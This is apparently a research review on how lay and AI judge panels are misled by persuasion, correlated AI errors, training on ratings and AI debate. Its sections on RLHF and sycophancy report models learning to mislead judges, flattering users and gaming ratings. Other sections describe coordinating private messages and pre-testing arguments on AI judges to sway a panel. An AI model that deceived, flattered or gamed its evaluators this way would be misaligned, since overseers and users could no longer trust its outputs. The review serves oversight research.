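Judges can make the same errors because they all read the same message, or because a persuader coordinates the separate messages it sends them. This can also happen without a persuader, if the judges ask the same few AI models for advice.

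### One message that everyone sees

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far a persuader can sway even a judge who reasons perfectly. In its main example, a judge starts out thinking that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results honestly. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time.

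The prosecutor does better with a less precise investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, it points to guilt for those 30 and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, sees that the odds of guilt are even, and convicts all 60. The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because the judge would stop convicting if more than half of the people who looked guilty were innocent.

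The same arithmetic applies to a panel that has to accept or reject a claim with a 30% chance of being true. If all the judges start with the same beliefs and see the same message, they all vote the same way. A panel of 10,000 accepts the claim exactly when a single judge would, so the limit on how often the claim is accepted is still 60%.

The panel is as accurate with the persuader as without it. Judges who ignored the persuader would reject every claim and be wrong about the 30% that are true. With the persuader, the judges accept all the true claims and an equal number of false ones, so they are still wrong 30% of the time, but all their errors now favour the persuader.

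A public message can do more damage when judges want different things. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which a proposal will benefit one of three voters by 1.1 and harm the other two by 1 each, but nobody knows which voter will benefit. With no information, all three would vote against it, and with full information, the two losers would. A politician who wants the proposal to pass can arrange a study that reveals only the name of one loser. The other two voters then each have an even chance of benefiting, so they expect a small gain and vote in favour. The proposal always passes and each voter loses 0.3 on average, although the study reported nothing false.

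On a factual question, all the judges presumably want the right answer, but that may not protect them. Alonso and Câmara show that a public message can leave a majority of voters worse off even when all the voters would agree if they knew the truth. The voters need only differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake, because the politician can then use different results to win over different majorities.

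### Separate messages to each judge

A persuader who writes to judges separately also has the advantage of needing to mislead only a majority of them. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) analyses this for a committee of three that needs two votes to pass a proposal. The proposal has a 30% chance of being beneficial, and members vote for it if they think it at least as likely to be beneficial as harmful. The same calculation applies to judges deciding whether a claim is true or false.

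The persuader tells everyone to accept every true claim. Each voter will keep following the persuader's advice only if at least half of the claims they are told to accept are true, so the persuader can mislead any one voter about at most three in seven false claims. Across the three voters, that allows nine misleading messages for every seven false claims. A misleading public message reaches all three voters and so counts as three of the nine, which means the panel accepts three false claims in seven. If the persuader instead misleads only two voters each time and tells the third the truth, the panel accepts an average of 4.5 false claims in seven, and 75% of all claims.

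In a large panel, the persuader has to mislead only just over half of the voters each time, and nearly six false claims in seven pass. Kerman and colleagues prove that with n voters, k votes needed and a prior probability λ that the claim is true, the highest possible acceptance rate is

λ(n + k)/k

or 100% if that is lower. For λ = 0.3 and a simple majority, this gives the second column below. The third column follows from it, and the last one shows what the persuader can still achieve against more sophisticated voters, discussed further on.

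| Voters | Claims accepted | Verdicts that are right | Claims accepted if voters are strategic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| 11 | 85% | 45% | 77% |
| 101 | 89% | 41% | 88% |
| Very many | 90% | 40% | 90% |

Each voter in this scheme is right 70% of the time, the same as if they had ignored the persuader. Yet the majority of a very large panel is right only 40% of the time. The persuader concentrates the errors on claims where it can mislead just over half the voters, which is enough to change the verdict, and causes no errors on the other claims.

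This would hardly show up in the usual measure of shared error, the correlation between any two voters' errors. On false claims, that correlation is 1 with the public message but only 0.125 with the private ones, for any odd number of voters. An organiser comparing the two figures would think the private messages much safer. Low correlation between pairs of judges is therefore weak reassurance when somebody is choosing whom to mislead.

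To gain from sending private messages, the persuader must coordinate them. If the three voters receive independent messages, each misleading three times in seven, the panel accepts only 58% of claims, slightly fewer than with a public message. With 101 voters it accepts about 35%, because fewer than half are usually misled at once, so Condorcet's argument holds. A single AI system that talked to every judge could coordinate what it told them. Separate copies of a model would need a common rule for which users to mislead.

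Private messages have an even larger advantage in other models. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, analyse a general version in which the persuader's payoff depends on which people it persuades. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) includes a seven-voter election in which private messages guarantee victory and no public message gives any chance of winning.

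### What the persuader needs

These results assume that the persuader commits in advance to a policy for what it will say when a claim is true and when it is false, and that the voters know the policy. Without commitment, a persuader who learned that a claim was false would want to recommend it anyway, and voters who expected this would ignore the recommendation. A model with a long public track record might come close to meeting this assumption, since its users can see how often its advice is right.

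Real judges may also give a message more credit than it deserves. The 60% and 90% limits apply only to judges who discount the persuader's advice correctly, so a persuader may exceed them with judges who trust it too much.

The 75% result also assumes that voters are *sincere*, meaning that each votes for whatever seems more likely given their own message. A *strategic* voter would consider when their vote could matter. In the three-voter scheme, one vote decides the outcome only when exactly two people are told to accept, and that happens only when the claim is false. A strategic voter told to accept should therefore vote to reject. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

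The persuader can get around strategic voting by misleading one more voter than it needs, so that no single vote is decisive. *Persuading sincere and strategic voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2024) confirms that the persuader's best private policy against strategic voters does this. In a panel of three, misleading an extra voter means misleading everyone, and the acceptance rate drops back to 60%. In a panel of 101, misleading one extra voter barely lowers the acceptance rate. Few lay judges would reason strategically in any case.

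Comparing messages is simpler and works better. The persuader never tells anyone to reject a true claim, so a misled voter who meets somebody with the opposite advice learns that the claim is false. In a large panel, whenever a false claim passes, about half of the voters were told to reject it. Asking one other voter at random would expose the deception about half the time, and asking three would expose it about seven times in eight. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies persuaders who must plan for people seeing each other's messages. In the worst case, the factor by which this reduces their payoff roughly doubles with each extra message that a person might see, until it reaches the number of people. Comparing messages gives no such protection against a public message, because everybody has the same one.

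A stricter voting rule also limits the effect of private messages. By the formula above, requiring a two-thirds majority on a very large panel would cut the acceptance rate from 90% to 75%, and requiring unanimity would cut it to 60%.

### Tailoring the argument to the person

The voters in Kerman and colleagues' example are identical, so the persuader doesn't need to know anything about them. An AI could also use what it knows about a person to write a more convincing argument. That might persuade more people, but it wouldn't make their errors independent, because they would all still move towards the same false answer.

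In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed far more answers than a single line with no argument did. A good generic argument might have done just as well as the conversation, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of tailoring.

### Asking the same few models

People can also share errors when nobody is trying to persuade them. If a thousand forecasters each consult one of three AI models, and the models make the same mistakes, the forecasts may contain much less independent information than they appear to.

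Spiro tested whether models make the same mistakes by giving 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of judges.

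That correlation of 0.77 is less striking than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half of the questions resolve yes, two models that picked their probabilities at random would have an error correlation of 0.75. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need human figures calculated the same way on the same questions. Better evidence of a shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

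Spiro then looked for signs that such errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For these questions, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before that month with those from the following February onwards. The community moved towards the models' answers, but it was also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that a gap of ten percentage points between the models and the community moved the community's forecasts by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance.

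The test could not rule out a modest influence. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the plausible range for a ten-point gap ran from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them. The models' forecasts dated from 2025, and nobody could have consulted those models in early 2023, so the test works only if the ChatGPT of that time leaned the same way. Metaculus users were unusually skilled forecasters, more accurate than all three models, and lay judges may rely on an AI's advice far more than they did.

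Human and AI errors may have been similar even before ChatGPT. When Spiro sorted questions into five topics, the community's biases before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of yes by 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. With only five topics, the match could be a coincidence, and it disappeared in the smaller set of later questions. But if Spiro is right, people who consult an AI to check their judgment may get an answer with the same mistake.

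### When good advice makes a crowd worse

Spiro cites *AI-augmented predictions*, a 2024 paper by Schoenegger, Park, Karger and Tetlock, which reports that AI assistants made individual forecasters more accurate. Whether the crowd's average also improves depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the crowd as a whole, not just with a typical member.

Suppose forecasters are typically off by 20 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. The average of a very large crowd is then typically off by 6.3 points. Now suppose they all consult an AI that is typically off by 15 points, and each moves halfway to its answer. If the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, each person's typical error falls from 20 to 12.5. But the crowd's error rises from 6.3 to 8.1, because every forecast now includes half of the AI's error, and averaging can't remove it.

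In this example, the crowd benefits only if the AI's typical error is below about 11. The AI would have to be even more accurate if it shared the crowd's biases. An AI that is more accurate than the whole crowd would help, but then there would be less reason to ask the crowd.

### Replacing people with AI judges

An organiser could avoid some of these problems by using AI judges instead of people. AI judges cost little, and a panel could include models from several companies, but models tend to fail on the same questions.

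Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, gave 18 models a set of news headlines, half of them genuine and half altered by swapping one social group for another, such as women for men. They compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier experiment. To measure how often two judges were right and wrong together, they used a statistic that is 0 when one judge's success is unrelated to the other's and 1 when one judge is right every time the other is. It averaged 0.86 between models and 0.39 between people. The odds that one model was right were roughly 13 times as high when another model was right as when it was wrong, while for two people they were just over twice as high. This is better evidence of shared mistakes than Spiro's correlation, because two judges who guessed at random would score about 0.

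Averaging helped the models less than it helped people. Accuracy rose from about 61% for a single model to 65% for the average of eight, while for people it rose from 55% to 61%. Averaging could also make a bias more consistent. The models' average showed a significant gender bias on altered headlines, though only a minority of the individual models did.

Combining people with models worked better than either alone, at least when the organiser chose the models well. Groups of eight that mixed people with the models that scored highest on a standard knowledge test were right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for those models alone. The mixed groups reached 81% with weights learned separately for each type of headline. Human groups with learned weights reached 75%, about the same as the high-scoring models, even though the average person was less accurate than every model tested. The experiment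 covered only one kind of task, and an organiser needs to know the right answers to similar questions to learn such weights.

The problem persisted with newer models in Douven's study of forecasts by 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On 94 questions resolved after the models' training data ended, the unweighted average of their forecasts was on the right side of 50% only 51% of the time. The models couldn't search the web, which makes recent events hard to predict. Two methods that learned weights from earlier questions were right 57% and 61% of the time.

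One of these methods seemed to give more weight to models whose errors differed from those of the others than to models that were accurate. It gave nine of the 15 models a negative weight, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. With so few models, the link between weight and independent errors could be due to chance.

AI crowds can still forecast as accurately as human ones. Douven describes another study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of 925 people. But that study had only 31 questions, and two crowds can be equally accurate overall while one is much easier to mislead with a single message.

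Discussion between models helps only if the models differ. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three and asked them to agree on an answer. The groups estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs, judged machine-learning papers and forecast football matches. On all three tasks, their agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their members' first guesses. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussing the disks or the papers, and the researchers did not test such groups on the football matches.

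On each of the three tasks, one model alone did better than the mixed groups. Google's model was best at counting disks and forecasting football, while Anthropic's was best at judging papers. An organiser who didn't know in advance which model to trust would still have had a reason to use a mixed group.

Nobody was trying to mislead the models on any of these tasks. A persuader facing an AI panel could run the same models, try thousands of versions of an argument on them, and send the panel one that has already persuaded them. Because models often make the same mistakes, an argument that fools one may well fool others, including models the persuader never tested. Trying thousands of versions on human judges would take far more time and money.

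## Models trained or selected on lay approval

Testing arguments on human judges is expensive, but AI developers and social media platforms already collect millions of lay ratings. They use these ratings to shape how models write, so a model can become more persuasive without anyone intending it.

### Picking the top-rated answer

Suppose a model writes several drafts of an answer, a very large crowd rates each one, and the developer keeps the draft with the highest approval. The drafts come in three kinds:

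- 90% are right, and 70% of people approve of them.
- 8% are wrong and unconvincing, and 40% of people approve of them.
- 2% are wrong but very persuasive, and 80% of people approve of them.

| Drafts per question | Chance that the chosen draft is right | Average approval of the chosen draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 68% |
| 3 | 94% | 71% |
| 10 | 82% | 72% |
| 100 | 13% | 79% |

With three drafts, selecting by lay approval helps because it removes the unconvincing mistakes. Adding more drafts makes a persuasive mistake more likely to appear, and once one does, it is always selected. A developer who tracked only approval would still see steady improvement.

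A bigger crowd makes a persuasive mistake more likely to win. If only ten people rate each of the 100 drafts, and the developer breaks ties at random, the winning draft is correct about 92% of the time. Ten ratings are too few to tell a persuasive mistake with 80% approval from correct drafts with 70%, so one of the many correct drafts usually comes top by luck. With a thousand ratings per draft, luck no longer decides the result, and the persuasive mistake wins whenever there is one.

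All this assumes that some false drafts please people more than true ones do. Without those 2%, the best-liked of ten drafts would almost always be right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 talked most people out of correct answers, which suggests that such drafts exist for at least some questions.

RLHF applies the same pressure more gradually, by making highly rated kinds of output more likely. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an output. The model in training can then try far more outputs than people could read.

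### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more accurate. After training, people accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The models were small even for 2024 and the judges had little time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

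A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may account for only part of the change.

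OpenAI also released the update partly because users in a trial seemed to like it, even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Such a trial is a poor check on a model trained to please, since adding users would only measure its appeal more precisely.

### Leaderboards that run on votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by lay votes. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

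Picking the highest of 27 scores rewards luck as well as appeal. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of ten points, the highest will be about 20 points too high. The site's operators replied that any developer could test variants and that the rankings reflected fresh votes from real people. New votes correct for luck but not for appeal, because a version that won because it appealed to the first voters will probably appeal to the next ones too.

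Meta's entry suggests how much style can affect a model's ranking. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. They had already introduced a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, but it can't adjust for flattery or false confidence unless somebody measures them.

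### AI writers on Community Notes

Community Notes is a larger test, and much of its data is public. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed that AI systems should write notes while people alone decided which ones to display, and that the AI writers should be trained on people's ratings. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note, calculate its score under the bridging algorithm, and use that score as the reward. They called the risk of polished but false notes "helpfulness hacking" and warned that a model might also assemble an impressive body of evidence for almost any claim.

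X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told the site that this growth showed how much people valued the notes.

The largest contributor is X's own Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe in detail. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed. Predicted or actual approval shapes its notes at almost every step:

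- One of its two writing models has had extra training on what raters previously found helpful.
- Each writing model drafts up to three notes, and the system keeps the one that another model expects raters to like best.
- A further model rejects notes that it expects to fail.
- Once a note has three ratings, the system can delete it if they suggest that it won't succeed.

X also gives AI writers a reason to optimise for "helpful" verdicts, because it lets writers with higher hit rates submit more notes. The hit rate is a writer's "helpful" verdicts minus its "not helpful" ones, divided by its number of notes. An established writer can submit up to 50 notes a day with a hit rate of 10%, and up to 500 with a hit rate of 20%.

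Choosing among three drafts is mild selection, and in the example above it improved accuracy. The other steps add more selection pressure. In the largest of X's four feeds of candidate posts, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks. It submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and 946 had a note displayed.

Some of the filters check evidence. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. If the note claims that a photograph is old, the cited page has to contain exactly the same photograph. A check like this can stop a note with an appealing error that raters would have missed, although X built the filters to catch notes that were unlikely to be displayed.

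### Better notes, or better liked?

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones helpful. The study treats the share found helpful as a measure of quality.

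That comparison favours the AI writers in at least two ways. They could write only about posts that users had already flagged, whereas people could write about anything. Deleting weak notes early also prevents them from receiving a "not helpful" verdict, and Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer's deletions had this effect in June 2026. If AI writers were already deleting weak notes early during R Street's study, the 88.8% is too high.

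Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. For three months they ran their own AI writer, which used one model to search for evidence and another to write. They compared its 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed a larger share of the human notes (18.0%) than of the AI notes (13.1%).

Much of that gap came from timing. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and early notes collect more ratings. When an AI note and a human note appeared within an hour of each other, X displayed about 22% of the AI notes and 23% of the human ones. The twofold advantage R Street reported therefore disappears when the notes cover the same posts at about the same time.

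Individual raters did like Li and Bakker's AI notes more. The average share of "helpful" ratings was higher in every political group:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% |

The preference was weaker when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71% of these comparisons and preferred the AI note in 54% of the rest.

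A few of Li and Bakker's results suggest that polish doesn't fully explain this preference. The AI notes kept about 85% of their advantage after adjustment for length, number of links, reading difficulty, tone and toxicity. The advantage also varied by topic, whereas polish alone would probably have helped on every topic. It was larger on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, which the AI writer had no special tools to detect.

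The reasons raters gave are less reassuring. Raters can attach tags to explain a rating, and they praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes and called AI notes argumentative less often. But among ratings that found some fault, 24.0% of those on AI notes and 22.6% of those on human notes carried the "incorrect" tag, a difference that could easily be chance. AI notes received fewer critical ratings, so a smaller share of all their raters probably thought them wrong. Still, the clearest gains were in sourcing and tone, which raters can judge without finding out whether the note is true.

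Raters did notice that many AI notes aren't needed. In R Street's data, they gave this reason for 51% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One rejected note correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. A crowd can notice that kind of mistake without doing any research.

Since February 2026, X has also let raters suggest changes to AI drafts, which a model then rewrites. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that these revisions raised the notes' helpfulness scores. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim raised the score by about 0.085, and formatting suggestions raised it by 0.081. Whether a suggestion was verifiable made no detectable difference. These estimates come from only 285 revisions, and most people who rated a first version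 didn't rate the second, so part of each change may reflect a different set of raters.

X publicly displayed only 1.8% of these notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The low figure doesn't necessarily mean that these notes were worse, because they had a median of only five raters each.

### Which accuracy checks were made

R Street didn't check whether the notes were true, and Miller and colleagues measured the Community Writer's success by its ratings. Li and Bakker looked up independent reliability scores for the websites the notes cited. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI notes' sources averaged 3.48, compared with 3.21 for the human notes' sources. A second set of scores gave a similar result. But the first set covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links, and a note can misreport a reliable source.

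Some developers build in a check of each note against its source. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an AI note writer that opens the page it has cited and has a model check that the text supports the note. Young added this step because language models often invent web addresses. The note writer also tended to claim that something hadn't happened after searching only a small sample of results, which this check wouldn't necessarily catch.

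In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared crowd approval of health notes with the verdicts of AI judges. The judges assessed, in three steps, whether the evidence was relevant, whether the note represented it faithfully, and whether the note helped the reader. Of the human-written notes that Community Notes raters had found helpful, 73% passed all three steps. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

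The other 27% weren't necessarily false, because a note could also fail for being irrelevant or unhelpful. The 97% accuracy rate in the medical audit of COVID-19 notes suggests that false notes were much rarer. Wu and colleagues' AI judges also scored notes by the larger AI models above human ones. That is some evidence of quality, but AI judges may miss the same problems that AI writers do.

A more direct test would pair AI and human notes with the same helpfulness score, then have experts check their accuracy without knowing who wrote them. If the AI notes were wrong more often, optimising for ratings would have raised their appeal faster than their accuracy. None of these studies ran this test, although X's public data include the notes and ratings it would need.

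*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes errors in two AI notes. One called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term as president, and the other said his presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters kept both notes from the public, but these mistakes were easy to spot, so they don't show how raters would handle a subtle one.

The best-known error caused damage even though raters never approved the note that contained it. In October 2025, the television channel MSNBC posted a video of large crowds in Boston at the No Kings protests against Trump. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note falsely saying that the video was from 2017. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that this account had published more notes since the start of September than any other contributor, human or AI.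 X never displayed the note to the public, but contributors have to see a draft to rate it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistake.

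## Panels of lay judges in AI debates

When an AI writes a Community Note, nobody has the job of arguing against it. Debate gives that job to a second AI.

### What an opponent can add

A rebuttal that every judge reads can remove a shared shift in their judgments, which averaging can't do. In the earlier example of 101 independent judges, a rebuttal that undid the effect of the misleading message would raise the majority's chance of being right from 16% back to 98%. But the false side's arguments also reach every judge, and if they move judges more than the true side's do, debate makes a large panel more reliably wrong.

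Early experiments gave some reason to expect the true side to gain more. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that consultancies left out the decisive evidence significantly more often than debates did, because a consultant defending the wrong answer had no opponent to supply it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and AI judges 76%, against baselines of 60% and 48%, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

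Those conditions favoured the honest side, because debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the hidden story. A dishonest debater could quote selectively but couldn't pass off an invented quotation as verified.

An opponent can also make the right point and still lose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the false argument, but the judge didn't use this information. A majority vote won't correct for this if most members of a panel miss the same point.

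Sometimes the honest debater can't find the flaw in a dishonest argument either. AISI describes earlier OpenAI studies in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were very hard to locate. When the honest debater misses the flaw, all the judges lack the same counter-argument, as they do in consultancy.

### Lay judges against Claude Opus 4.5

Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test of pooled lay judgment against a capable arguer. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

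Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. People recruited online chose a statement and said how confident they were, then answered again after reading the arguments. They did not look anything up at any stage. The researchers kept 507 responses and balanced the sample so that roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

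| Procedure | Sample | Right before | Right after the AI's arguments | Right after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, judged alone | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
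| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gains in the second, third and fourth rows, but it could explain the changes in the others.

Consultancy changed more minds than debate. After consultancy, 34 of the 80 people switched answers, 16 towards the truth and 18 away from it. Of the 92 who judged a debate alone, 23 switched, 19 towards the truth and 4 away from it. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

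The consultancy average does not show how often judges accepted a false statement when Claude argued for it, which is what a panel organiser most needs to know. It combines those sessions with ones in which Claude argued for the true statement. If Claude were equally persuasive in both, the average would stay near 50% even if large majorities accepted every false statement it defended.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate. The 92 people who judged alone started at 41% correct, worse than guessing, whereas people in the two discussion conditions started at 50% to 52% and then read the same kind of debate. Across all three conditions, the 324 people went from 48% correct to 59%. That is still a clear improvement, with 58 people moving towards the truth and 25 away from it.

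### What the votes add

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and then counted their answers, so nobody in the groups served on a panel.

Majority votes in groups of three judges were right 62.5% of the time (45 of 72 groups). Condorcet's theorem predicts 63% for three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time, so the result is consistent with judges making largely separate errors after reading the same debate. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with a majority vote being no more accurate than a single judge. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups, too small a difference to show that it works better.

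The groups' starting beliefs mattered much more. Where most members had started with the true general belief, the majority was right after the debate in 30 of 36 groups. Where most had started with the false one, debate raised the number of groups with a correct majority from 7 to only 15 of 36. People who started with the false belief and judged alone were right 44% of the time after the debate, so a larger panel of them would do worse than a smaller one.

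Discussion after the debate didn't help. Groups of two to four people chatted for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Seven people gave up a right answer and six switched to one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other discussion condition, each person talked to two AI models that argued for opposite statements. This produced a small gain that could be due to chance.

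### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters. On its own, this model could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers instructed each copy to start from either the true or the false general belief. Majority votes were right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. With confidence weighting, the figures were 55.3% and 62.1%. Both differences between the three-judge and seven-judge panels could be due to chance.

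This is weak evidence about panel size because of how the researchers assigned beliefs to the judges. In half of the panels, judges told to hold the false belief outnumbered the others by one. Single judges given the false belief were right only 8% of the time after a debate, compared with 93% for those given the true belief. A panel's vote will therefore mostly match the belief given to its majority, and will be right about half the time whether the panel has three members or seven.

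In discussions among three judges that were identical models, a judge who disagreed with the other two was about three times as likely to switch as a judge in the majority. Lone dissenters switched 26% of the time when they were right, but only 18% of the time when they were wrong. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

In panels that mixed models from three companies, lone judges were more likely to accept a correction than to give up a right answer. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic personas, so either the models or the personas could explain the benefit. They didn't test voting in mixed panels.

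Mixing models doesn't guarantee a much more accurate jury. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well all ten possible three-member juries from a set of five small models could judge whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

AI judges can also make one kind of mistake more often than another. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that in 14 of 20 combinations of models and procedures, at least 70% of the judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers rather than rejections of right ones. The same researchers report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

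Debate may still help during training. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared two ways of using an AI judge's ratings to train models on mathematics problems. A model trained without an opponent learned to get high ratings without solving the problems correctly, and training through debate reduced this.

A toy experiment in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* suggests that the opponent's arguments may not be the only reason debate helps judges. AI agents tried to influence a judge's classification of an image. When the judge didn't adapt, its accuracy fell under consultancy as the agent grew more capable, but stayed level under debate. However, debate barely beat a simpler method that pooled the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. That method removes the persuasive agent, whereas a panel adds more people to listen to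 it.

### Changing the rhetoric but not the evidence

Carro and colleagues' debaters argued as well as they could within the rules, but the researchers didn't study particular rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the quiz experiment with Claude, studied such tricks in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of their 369 participants judged one of 68 AI debates about a detective story, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants received a bonus for choosing correctly.

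In 64 of the debates, one side used a technique designed to exploit a bias:

- *anchoring*, which keeps returning to the facts from the opening speech;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two explanations;
- legal or technical jargon;
- extra length.

The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. They did so whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but any one of them could be due to chance.

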